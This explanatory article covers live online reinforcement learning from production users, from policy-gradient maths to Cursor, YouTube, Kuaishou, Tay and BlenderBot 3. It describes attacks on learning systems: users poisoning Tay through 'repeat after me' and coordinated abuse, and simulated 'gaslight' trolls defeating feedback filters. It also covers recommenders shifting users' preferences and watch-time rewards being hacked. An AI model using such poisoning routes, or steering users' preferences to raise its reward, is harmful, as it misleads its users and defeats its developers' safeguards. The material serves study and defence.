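# Live Online Reinforcement Learning from Production Users

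## What it means to train a model on its live users

Live online reinforcement learning is the practice of repeatedly retraining a deployed AI model on its users' reactions. Suppose a code editor suggests an edit while a programmer types. The programmer could press Tab to accept it, but ignores it and types something else, so the editor logs a rejection. The developer's training system turns that rejection into a number, say −1, and combines it with the numbers from a great many other suggestions to adjust the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. The adjusted model is slightly less likely to make that kind of suggestion in similar places. It then goes out to other users, whose acceptances and rejections are used for the next adjustment. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that one cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours at the code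 editor Cursor. They write that most other developers train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' judgements and give users a new model every few months.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model is called a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible output a probability in a given situation. The training system assigns each output a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to raise the average reward. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model's weights, so a programmer who works in Cursor all day may use several checkpoints of what looks like a single product.

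### From rewards to new weights

Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives output $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ for the reward, and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward. The policy-gradient formula is then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

The left side is the gradient of the average reward, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that average fastest. On the right, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction that makes output $a$ more likely in situation $s$. The training system multiplies this direction by the output's reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the results over the situations that come up and the outputs the model produces in them. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a positive reward makes an output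 more likely and a negative reward makes it less likely.

In a single situation $s$, the average reward is $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) R(a)$. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so the gradient is $\sum_a R(a) \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, this sum is the average of $R(a) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ over the model's own outputs. Users affect the formula only through $R$, which makes it practical here because the developer only has to record which suggestions programmers accept or refuse, without explaining why.

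A model with two possible outputs shows the formula at work. Say it gives output A with probability 0.4 and output B with probability 0.6, and has one weight that sets the balance between them. An acceptance counts +1 and a rejection −1. Users accept A nine times in ten and B seven times in ten, so A earns 0.8 on average and B earns 0.4. If the weight sets the probability through the usual logistic curve, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.6 for A and −0.4 for B. The formula gives

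$$0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 \;+\; 0.6 \times 0.4 \times (-0.4) \;=\; 0.192 - 0.096 \;=\; 0.096$$

The total is positive, so the weight goes up, and a step of size 1 takes A from 40% to about 42%. Both outputs earned positive rewards, and each reward moved the weight in the direction that makes its output more likely. A had the larger effect because it earns more each time it appears.

A real training system receives individual acceptances and rejections, not the figures 0.8 and 0.4. Any one of these responses can mislead. For example, users reject A one time in ten, and each of those rejections pushes the model away from the better output. Only the average over many responses is reliable. The textbook's standard way to reduce this noise is to subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the batch average, so that an output counts as good only if it beats the usual result. This leaves the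 expected gradient unchanged.

The formula also depends on the model varying its outputs. A model that never produced A could not learn that users prefer it. The policy therefore has to act partly at random, so at any moment some users are seeing an output that the current model gives a fairly low probability.

### On-policy and off-policy data

The average in the formula runs over outputs of the very model that is being updated. Data that meets this condition is on-policy. Data from an earlier or different version is off-policy, and it can do real damage. Keep the example above, but suppose the responses come from an older checkpoint that showed A only one time in ten. The same calculation becomes

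$$0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 \;+\; 0.9 \times 0.4 \times (-0.4) \;=\; -0.096$$

and the update now moves the model away from the output that users like better, simply because B fills so much of the log. There are corrections. Subtracting the average reward restores the right direction in a case this small, though not the right size. Weighting each record by the ratio of its new probability to its old one restores both, but for an output hundreds of words long the ratio is a product of hundreds of factors, and a handful of records can end up dominating the update.

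*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) measured the problem by training Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on grade-school math problems. As the training data became more off-policy, the plain formula made the model substantially less accurate, and PPO, a common variant that limits the size of each step, stopped producing gains. The paper proposes a method that stays stable by treating negatively rewarded examples more carefully, which suggests that stale data makes training harder but doesn't rule it out.

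This drawback explains the hurry at Cursor. After an update, every stored response comes from the previous policy, so getting fresh on-policy data means giving users the new checkpoint and waiting for them to react. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes work on the company's coding agent and gives another reason, which is that off-policy training would raise the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still improves the reward.

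However, on-policy data doesn't have to come from live users. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes new answers to stored prompts, and a second model, which the developer has trained on people's comparisons between answers, scores them. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) classes this as on-policy because the answers are fresh samples from the current model. In live training, the model also interacts with real users. In the Composer post, Jackson and colleagues argue that a developer can simulate the computer an agent works on far more easily than the person who directs it.

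### Three tests

A system has to meet three conditions to count as live online RL. Training must change the model's weights. The training signal must come from real users of the deployed model. The updated model must reach users soon enough that their responses to it supply the next round of data. Several familiar practices meet some of these conditions but not all.

Chat memory does not change a model's weights. When a chatbot remembers that a user dislikes bullet points, it has usually saved a note and added it to the start of the next conversation. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a model can infer from a user's correction how to do better, but the improvement disappears once the correction is no longer in its context. Agents can still improve somewhat by using stored notes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents built on Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet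 5 that learn from deployment feedback with their weights frozen.

A model's notes can also be used to train it. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had small models play two text-based games and write down what they had learned. The researchers then trained each model, without the notes, to match the outputs of a frozen copy that had them. This put the lessons into the model's weights, and the improved model went back to the games to gather more. The cycle resembles a live loop, but the experience came from games instead of people, and the method uses no reward.

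Rewriting a prompt does not change the model's weights either. In July 2025, after users noticed Grok 4 searching for Elon Musk's posts, xAI reworded the instructions that the chatbot receives before every conversation, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded on his blog. Users' complaints led to a change in the product within days, but employees made that change by reading the complaints and writing new sentences in the prompt, and deleting those sentences would have undone it.

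Filters are harder to classify. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain relate that Parth Thakkar found one in GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, in 2022. A small statistical model computed a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. Such a filter changes what users see but doesn't change the model that writes the suggestions. A developer could make the filter learn live by refitting it every hour on new responses, but it would only learn to predict acceptance, and the suggestions would not improve.

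Ratings by paid workers change the model's weights, and can do so on a regular schedule. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes "iterated online RLHF". Anthropic trained the best model it could, had crowdworkers compare that model's responses, combined the comparisons with its existing data, trained a new scoring model and a new assistant on the result, and repeated the process. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the interval between rounds as about a week. The Anthropic paper notes that its use of "online" is unconventional, because each round trains a new model instead of continuing to train the same one.

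Its results do support the case for fresh data. In a controlled test, one training run used about 44,000 comparisons from the original dataset. The other used the same number, split evenly between that dataset, responses picked as the best of several samples, and responses from the iterated models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant from the mixed run. The test measured only helpfulness, and the judges were paid to compare answers. A programmer who deletes a suggestion judges it only as a by-product of trying to finish some code, so that judgement is cheaper to collect but harder to interpret.

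Batch retraining on logs is the closest to live training, since real users supply the data and the weights change. The developer collects interactions over weeks or months and uses them in a separate training run for a later release. Grok 4.5 is a recent example. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, was releasing the model after training it alongside Cursor. Cursor says the training data included trillions of tokens (word fragments) that capture real interactions between developers and coding agents. Its description does not make clear whether users' reactions served as rewards or the model only learned to continue the recorded text. In either case, the users in the logs were responding to earlier models, not to Grok 4.5.

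NeuralOS, a research system, meets the conditions on weights and users but does not use reinforcement learning. It imitates a computer's operating system by predicting the next screen image from mouse and keyboard input. *Interactive Training* (2025) reports that the developers collected 746 recorded sequences from online users over 14 days, trained the model on them, and kept uploading new checkpoints to the public site during training. This is live learning from demonstrations, because the model learned to copy what happened on the recorded screens, without rewards for its outputs.

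### How fast is live?

The condition about returning to users is a matter of degree. A developer that trains each year's model on the previous year's logs also has a loop, but a very slow one. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) describes the range by how training data is sampled. Offline training takes no samples from the current model. Purely on-policy training samples from the latest version and updates it immediately. Batched on-policy training, which lies between them, collects a large set of outputs, changes the model substantially by training on that set, and then collects again.

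RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's loop with one of the shortest training cycles. The system counts a suggestion as rejected if the user has not pressed Tab within 10 seconds, sends the result straight to training, and copies the new weights back to the assistant, so a cycle could in principle last minutes. Cursor's two documented loops take hours, Anthropic's rounds with crowdworkers took about a week, and named releases come months apart. A longer cycle leaves more time to test each version before anyone uses it, but the data then comes from a model that differs more from the one being trained.

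From here on, live online RL means a training loop that completes each cycle within about a day and does not wait for a named release, while batch retraining means one that takes weeks or months. The cutoff is partly a convention, since a three-day loop would use the same mathematics on slightly older data.

Two language-model products train on their live users, according to their developers. Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and learns from whether the programmer accepts it. Composer, a coding agent from the same company, carries out whole tasks and learns from what users do with the results. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August (Cursor, 2026). Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, is the best-known precedent for learning among hostile users. Recommender systems, which choose the next video, article or advertisement a person sees, were learning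 from live users' clicks well before any of these products existed.

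## Recommender systems, the oldest live learning loops

A recommender system's live learning loop is simpler than a language model's because each action is a choice among existing items and users usually react within seconds.

### Contextual bandits

The standard model of this loop is the contextual bandit, named after the one-armed bandits in casinos. A gambler who pulls one machine's lever finds out what that machine pays and nothing about the others. On a news site, when a visitor arrives, the system retrieves stored features of that visitor and of each available article, estimates the chance of a click on each article, and displays one. It records 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise, then updates its estimate for the displayed article before the next visitor arrives. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, define the contextual bandit as reinforcement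 learning with a single step, in which the choice affects the immediate reward but not the situation the system faces at its next choice.

A system that always displays the article with the best estimated click rate can get stuck on a worse one. Suppose article A's true click rate is 6% and article B's is 4%. After 50 showings each, A happens to have one click and B two, so the estimates are 2% and 4%. The system now displays only B. B's estimate stays near 4%, and A's stays at 2% because A is no longer shown. If the system instead shows one visitor in ten a random article, A gets about 500 more showings and 30 more clicks over the next 10,000 visitors. A's estimate rises to 5.6%, and the system switches to the better article. This rule is called ε-greedy, where ε is the share of random choices.

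Random exploration is wasteful, since it spends as many showings on articles that are clearly bad as on articles that are merely unfamiliar. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, proposed a method called LinUCB that gives each article a bonus for uncertainty. It displays the article with the highest value of

$$\hat{\theta}_a^\top x + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}$$

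Here $x$ is a list of numbers describing the visitor, and $\hat{\theta}_a$ holds the weights learned for article $a$, so the first term is the estimated click rate. The matrix $A_a$ grows each time the system shows the article, so the second term shrinks fastest for visitors like those who have already seen it. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight given to uncertainty.

Li and colleagues tested the method on the main news panel of Yahoo's front page, where editors kept a pool of articles that changed hourly. In May 2009 Yahoo gave a random slice of visits a randomly chosen article and recorded whether the visitor clicked. The researchers then replayed about 36 million of these visits. When the algorithm under test chose the article that Yahoo had displayed, they kept the visit and let the algorithm learn from the visitor's response. Otherwise they discarded the visit. Because the original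 choices were random, the remaining visits are a fair sample of what the algorithm would have met live, provided visits don't influence one another.

LinUCB earned 12.5% more clicks than an ε-greedy bandit that ignored visitors' features. It also beat, by about 11%, a policy that ignored features but used hindsight to pick the most popular article, so the gain came from matching articles to people. When the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data, a version of LinUCB that shared information between articles earned 20% more clicks than ε-greedy. Exploration reduced clicks in the replay. With ε-greedy, visitors clicked about 17% less often in the slice of traffic used for experimenting than in the slice where the system applied the results. With the basic LinUCB, the drop was about 8%.

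### Learning from older policies at YouTube

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube model that selects candidates from millions of videos for the home page and for the panel beside each video. A separate model then ranks the candidates. Chen and colleagues trained the first model with the policy-gradient formula, using a reward built from clicks and watch time over the following 4 to 10 hours. New events entered training in under 24 hours. Most of the logs recorded choices by earlier versions of the model or by other recommenders on the site, so the data was off-policy.

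The correction is importance weighting. Write $\beta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the old policy gave to item $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the new policy's probability. For any quantity $f(a)$, including the reward times the gradient of the log-probability,

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, f(a) \;=\; \sum_a \beta(a \mid s)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}\, f(a)$$

The left side is the average over the new policy's choices, which training needs. The right side is an average over the old policy's logged choices, with each record multiplied by the new probability divided by the old one. The identity requires $\beta$ to be above zero wherever $\pi$ is. Weighting cannot recover users' reactions to a video the old system never showed, so learning from logs also requires some exploration.

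Take the two-output model from the previous section, which gives A a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.6, and the older checkpoint that gave them 0.1 and 0.9. Records of A get a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and records of B get 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. The gradient that pointed the wrong way becomes

$$0.1 \times 4 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 \;+\; 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.4 \times (-0.4) \;=\; 0.096$$

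which is exactly the on-policy answer.

That calculation uses long-run averages, but a real log is finite. Suppose the new policy gives a video a probability of 0.2, the old one gave it 0.001, and half of the people who see it watch it. Its weight is 200, and its correct contribution to the average reward is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. In a log of 1,000 recommendations, the video appears about once. In about 61% of such logs, nobody watched it, so the estimated contribution is 0. If one person watched, the estimate is 0.2, and if two did, it is 0.4. The estimates average 0.1 over many logs, but training uses a single log, whose estimate is far off.

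Chen and colleagues found that capping the weight was the most useful remedy, and the production system used a cap of about 20. In the example, a cap of 20 shrinks the swings tenfold but cuts the average estimate from 0.1 to 0.01, so the system underrates a video it has rarely shown. Even so, when they raised the cap to about 148, time spent watching fell by 0.52%, which they attribute to the model overfitting to a few logged choices that happened to earn high rewards.

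The production system needed two more approximations. YouTube could not log the old probabilities for all its recommenders, so the researchers trained a second output layer to estimate them from the logged choices. They also accepted a small bias by ignoring the ratios for later steps in a user's session, whose product can grow very large. Recommender developers still face this problem. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a system that learns only from existing logs and multiplies the ratios over several steps.

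Chen and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation with ten items, whose rewards ranged from 1 to 10, and an old policy that favoured the worst ones. With weights, the new policy learned to pick the best item. Without them, training converged to a policy that picked it less than 5% of the time, because the new policy partly copied the old one's choices.

The live result was more modest. The correction nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the top ranks, but time spent watching did not change significantly. The number of videos viewed rose by 0.53%, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of more enjoyment, although it could also mean that people gave up on videos slightly sooner.

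A further change did raise viewing time, by 0.85%. The standard correction keeps raising the probability of the single best video, even though a page shows many. The "top-K" version multiplies each update by $K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$, where $K$ is roughly the number of videos on the page. With $K$ = 16, the multiplier is almost 16 for a video the model hardly ever nominates and about 0.6 at a probability of 0.2, so other good videos can be nominated too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that each improved system became the baseline for the next test, so these percentages can't be added to get a total gain.

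### Updates within minutes at ByteDance

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built a system to shorten the delay between user actions and model updates. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes how the system matches each user action with the features stored when the item was displayed, trains on the result as it streams in, and copies new parameters to the machines serving users. The models take up several terabytes, too much to copy every few minutes. But most of that is a table with a separate list of numbers for each user and each item, and only a small part of it changes in any short period. Monolith therefore sends only the changed entries every few minutes. In the paper's example, 100,000 changed entries come to about 400 megabytes a minute. The shared neural network that combines these entries changes more slowly, so Monolith sends it once a day, when traffic is lowest.

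Monolith is a live learning system but not strictly a reinforcement learning one, because its models learn to predict what users will do and other parts of the product act on those predictions. It still provides some of the clearest evidence on how much the speed of updates matters. Liu and colleagues simulated online training on a public advertising dataset, using five days of data for initial training and two days for updates. They measured AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one.

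| Time between updates | AUC with online training | AUC with batch training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the update interval should be as short as possible. Their table supports a weaker claim, because shortening the interval from five hours to one gained 0.12 points, but shortening it from one hour to 30 minutes gained only 0.02. In a live A/B test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved AUC by 14% to 18% over batch training on each of seven days. This gain is far larger, but the test did not compare update intervals. Without the underlying scores or the age of the batch model, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from updating within minutes and how much from avoiding a stale model.

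### Reinforcement learning at Kuaishou

The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou has since built recommenders that work much like language models. Its OneRec system gives each video a code of three tokens and recommends a video by generating its code. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a test on feeds with 400 million daily users, in which a version trained by reinforcement learning matched the company's older multi-stage recommender on time spent in the app. A model that predicted users' reactions supplied the rewards.

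*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) replaces those predictions with users' actual reactions. Raw watch time would favour long videos, so the system compares each viewing with the same user's history on videos of similar length. The top quarter of each training batch gets +1, any video the user marked with "dislike" gets −1, and the rest get 0.

The negative rewards made some training steps too large. The policy-gradient formula in effect divides each step by the output's probability, so penalizing a video that already has a probability of 0.01 multiplies the step by 100. For disliked videos, OneRec-V2 instead divides by at least one minus the probability, here 0.99, which keeps the step small.

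Kuaishou also tested on-policy data directly in the field. By then OneRec was serving a quarter of the traffic, so the developers could train one version only on reactions to the older recommender's choices and another on about the same amount of data, but with reactions to OneRec's own choices mixed in. Compared with the first OneRec, the version without its own data lowered comments on the main app by 5.0% and video views by 0.9%. The version with its own data raised comments by 6.4% and views by 0.7%, and also did better on time in the app. Including OneRec's own data turned several losses into gains, but the gain in watch time was smaller, at 0.6% against 1.1% without it.

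Rewards from real users can still be hacked, contrary to the report's claim, because watch time is only a stand-in for whether people are glad they watched. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) cite laboratory studies in which news readers and Spotify listeners disliked half of what they clicked on. They also tested a method that infers satisfaction from patterns of feedback, using data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users. A version that could not distinguish strong approval from strong disapproval increased dislikes by an estimated 34%.

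Kuaishou found a different drawback when it sent all requests from 1% of users to OneRec-V2. Likes, comments and shares rose sharply, but views of "cold-start" videos, new ones with little history, fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on its lighter version. The test compared OneRec-V2 with the first OneRec, which differs in design as well as in rewards, so the drop cannot be attributed to learning from users alone. A later system, *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026), has a separate component for new videos with its own quota of recommendations. In a week-long test at Kwai Brazil, Kuaishou's service there, its cold-start measure rose by 2.1%.

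### Learning from behaviour the system has shaped

A recommender that seldom shows new videos collects few reactions to them, so the next version has little evidence in their favour and may show them even less. Exploration and importance weights can counteract this feedback loop, because the problem is which items the log covers. They do not help if the recommendations change the users. Someone who sees a lot of one kind of video may come to prefer it, or may leave the service, and the next round of data then comes from a different audience. The contextual bandit setting assumes this does not happen, and so does Yahoo's replay, in which every click happened before the algorithm under test made any choice.

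Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system scored on predicting clicks can improve its score either by predicting better or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Training on immediate results normally keeps the system from learning to change its users, because the benefit arrives only later. They study when a system learns to do so anyway.

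One of its tests is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A learner that counts only the present reward should never cooperate, and agents given ordinary training did not. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the reward was unchanged, because copying the best performers selected for behaviour that increases later rewards.

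They repeated the comparison in a simulated news service. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. The simulation assumes that showing an article raises interest in its topic and that poorly served users gradually leave, so some change was certain with or without population-based training. Rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment fixed the problem in the simple game but not in the news simulation. A company that A/B tests several recommenders for weeks and keeps the winner might likewise select one that changes its users' interests or which users stay, though this is an inference from a toy model.

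Reinforcement learning over a longer horizon doesn't need such an accident, because the reward includes the later benefit directly. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences change in response to what they see. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove those preferences towards a single point, and one that optimised only for the next click did so to a lesser extent. The researchers then trained a model on past interactions to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would shift users' preferences. They penalised shifts that differed from those expected under random recommendations. On their measure, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-term one, which scored 40% worse than the penalised one.

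Both papers use only simulated users, and the size of their effects depends on how the researchers assumed people change. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice. Live tests found small effects on overall use even when the recommendations changed a great deal. YouTube's correction greatly changed the mix of nominated videos but did not significantly change viewing time. Sending all requests to OneRec-V2 raised time in the app by 0.4% on one feed and 1.0% on the other. These results suggest that a new recommender does not quickly transform how much people watch. However, all of the tests could have missed a slow change in taste, because they lasted days or weeks, compared one recommender with another, and measured viewing rather than preferences. The mechanism is plausible and the incentive is real, but these studies do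 not show how large the effect is in actual products.

### What changes with a language model

A recommender chooses among existing items. There may be millions of them, and the selection may change every hour, but each item exists before the system shows it, so the company can inspect it or take it down. Yahoo's editors, for example, had approved every article that its bandit could choose. A language model composes its output, and a 100-token reply from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{500}$ possible forms. Longer outputs also make importance weighting harder. If the new policy makes each token just 5% more likely than the old one, the importance weight is about 1.16 for a three-token OneRec code but about 131 for a 100-token reply, well above YouTube's cap.

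A poor recommendation also takes up only a glance or a few seconds of the viewer's time, and the page offers alternatives, so exploration carries fairly little risk. Even so, YouTube rejected purely random exploration because it would probably have produced inappropriate recommendations, and sampled only from videos its model already rated highly. A language model that explores may give someone a wrong answer or faulty code, and the person may act on it before anyone notices.

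Mistakes are also easier to undo in a recommender than in a language model. Developers of either can restore an earlier checkpoint, though this does not reverse changes in users. A recommender's engineers can also delete a single video so that the system will never show it again. A language model stores what it has learned in weights that it uses for every reply. If it has learned to produce an offensive sentence, blocking that sentence does not stop it from expressing the same idea in other words.

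## Tay and the problem of hostile users

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it down in less than a day. Tay wrote in the style of a teenage girl, for an audience aged 18 to 24. According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft had trained its language on anonymised public data, and Tay would record its conversations to tailor its replies to particular people. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* adds that the training material included writing by professional comedians. AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) noted that Tay's Twitter profile told users it would get smarter as they talked to it.

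O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad* recounts that within hours someone on the forum 4chan had posted a link to the account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Users also discovered that Tay would repeat any text that followed "repeat after me". The account was soon posting support for Nazis and insults aimed at women and black people. Microsoft deleted the posts, but screenshots had already spread. Tay's last message said that it needed sleep after so many conversations.

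Microsoft's explanation shifted over the next two days. It first described Tay as a machine learning project and said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Ingram, 2016). In a second statement, reported in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*, it blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". The first statement suggests that users had changed the bot, while the second would also fit a bot that had never changed. On the Friday, Peter Lee, head of Microsoft's research division, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). BBC's *Tay* quotes the company's description of a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

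Tay came back briefly on 30 March. The account sent the message "You are too fast, please take a rest" to users several times a second and posted 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, according to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture. Microsoft told CNBC that it had reactivated the account by mistake. The repeated message looks like a stock reply stuck in a loop, so the episode gives no evidence about learning.

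### What Tay may have learned

Much of what Tay posted required no learning. A few lines of ordinary code can repeat what a user has just typed, and Walker (2016) blamed part of the trouble on poorly conceived programming of this kind. According to Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets*, one of the most notorious posts, a call for genocide, was probably dictated by a user.

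But it also reported that people had dictated only some of the offensive posts, and eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* says that Tay went from parroting offensive material to generating its own. The best-known example is a reply that nobody had dictated. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered, "It was made up". This doesn't show that Tay had learned the reply from users, because the same four words would fit thousands of questions, and a bot that matches common replies to common questions could have picked them up from public data before launch. Tay could also have drawn on stored conversations without any change to its weights. To tell these explanations apart, Microsoft would have had to put the same question to a copy of Tay that had never talked to the public, and it has not published such a comparison.

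Later security catalogues state more definitely that Tay learned from its users. In 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, released a list of attacks on machine learning systems, announced in Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reports that Microsoft drew on its experience with Tay. The list's entry on Tay, in a copy hosted by Hack Liberty, says that the bot used its conversations as training data and that users poisoned this data. MITRE's later catalogue, ATLAS, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, adds that attackers used "repeat after me" to skew the dataset. If that is right, each sentence that users made Tay repeat also became training material for its later replies.

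None of these documents describes a learning algorithm for Tay, and Microsoft never published one. If Tay learned by imitating logged sentences, it resembled NeuralOS, which learned from its users without rewards. Tay is a precedent for a product whose maker expected it to learn from the public, but it is not a documented case of live online RL.

### BlenderBot 3 and its users

Six years later, Meta released a public chatbot with hostile users in mind. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 175-billion-parameter model on a website open to adults in the United States. Users could give each message a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and could choose a reason for a thumbs down, such as "off topic" or "rude". According to a footnote to the paper's title, training would take place in successive large batches and "the model is not updated online". This batch retraining gave Meta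 months to examine the feedback before using it.

The users' feedback was informative but noisy. Shuster and colleagues asked paid crowdworkers to judge an early sample of messages that users had already rated. The crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. The test was tilted towards dislikes, because one negative vote from three crowdworkers counted as a dislike. Crowdworkers also judged 31% of the users' own messages to be poor, and 42% of those poor messages to be rude or inappropriate.

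The full collection contained more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, used it to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. They counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cutoff they admit is fairly arbitrary. They classed about 30% of participants as adversarial.

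Many of these hostile users still gave honest ratings. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 81% of the messages that users had liked and 77% of those with no rating. Likes were therefore still informative, though less so than in ordinary conversations, where the figures were 92% and 85%. When users marked a message as nonsensical, crowdworkers agreed with them slightly more often in adversarial conversations than in ordinary ones. A developer who discards all feedback from rude users may therefore lose accurate reports of the chatbot's mistakes.

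### Telling helpers from trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues built the filters for this project and described them in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). Their benchmark simulates users who each label about ten messages as safe or unsafe. Half are "helpers", who label everything correctly, and half are "trolls", all of the same kind. A classifier learns from 200 of these labels, and the researchers test it on correctly labeled messages.

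The simplest filter works on single examples. The researchers split the data into several parts and, for each part, train a classifier on all the others. They then compare the classifier's predictions with the users' labels for that part and delete every example where the two disagree. A user-level filter makes the same comparison but deletes all of a user's examples if their share of disagreements exceeds a threshold. The combined filter first removes the worst users, then removes individual suspicious labels from the remaining users.

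The table gives the classifier's error rate after training, where 50% would be guessing.

| Kind of troll | Simulated behaviour | No filter | Example filter | Combined filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary messages, 80% of labels reversed | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| Master | Hard-to-judge messages, 80% of labels reversed | 29% | 18% | 11% |
| Lazy | Ordinary messages, 80% of labels random | 16% | 8% | 8% |
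| Safe | Labels everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% |
| Unsafe | Labels everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% |
| Gaslight | Only hard-to-spot unsafe messages, all labelled safe | 21% | 31% | 28% |

A perfect filter, built with knowledge of which labels were false, would have reached 8% against standard trolls, so the combined filter closed most of the gap. It does better than the example filter because a single odd label may be a mistake, but a user who gives eight odd labels out of ten is probably doing so deliberately. Only removing suspicious users was less effective, at 23%, because even a troll who reverses 80% of labels gets the rest right, and those correct labels are lost.

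No filter worked against the gaslight trolls. They supplied the only examples of hard-to-spot unsafe messages and always mislabeled them, so the classifiers used for checking had no correctly labeled examples of these messages to learn from. The example filter did more harm than good here, since only 29% of what it deleted was trolling and it missed 88% of the trolling in the data.

Even where filtering worked, it also deleted good data. Against standard trolls, the combined filter caught 83% of the bad examples, but 46% of the examples it deleted were good. With no trolls present, the filter raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

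Ju and colleagues also tried their approach on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. The task was to detect bad messages rather than false labels, and a method that took account of a user's other messages did better than one that assessed each message alone. They did not study repeated rounds of training, in which they say errors might either compound or correct themselves.

On the larger BlenderBot dataset, user-level filtering made only a small difference. Xu and colleagues trained a scoring model to predict whether a message was good. Trained on 94,428 user ratings, the model was 80.7% accurate, and removing users who disagreed too often with its predictions raised this to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 crowdworker labels, about a quarter as many, gave 88.8%, and adding the filtered user ratings raised that only to 89.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the crowdworker labels,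 because crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers for the test.

How the developers used the data mattered more. When they trained a small version of the chatbot to imitate the human side of the conversations, the share of its replies that the scoring model approved fell from 83% to 79%. This is close to what people feared had happened to Tay. Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised the share to 85%. When the developers used those ratings to train a scoring model, and had that model label all the chatbot's messages, the share rose to almost 90%. Human evaluators of the full-size models rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's responses as good, compared with 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's.

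### Poisoning through feedback

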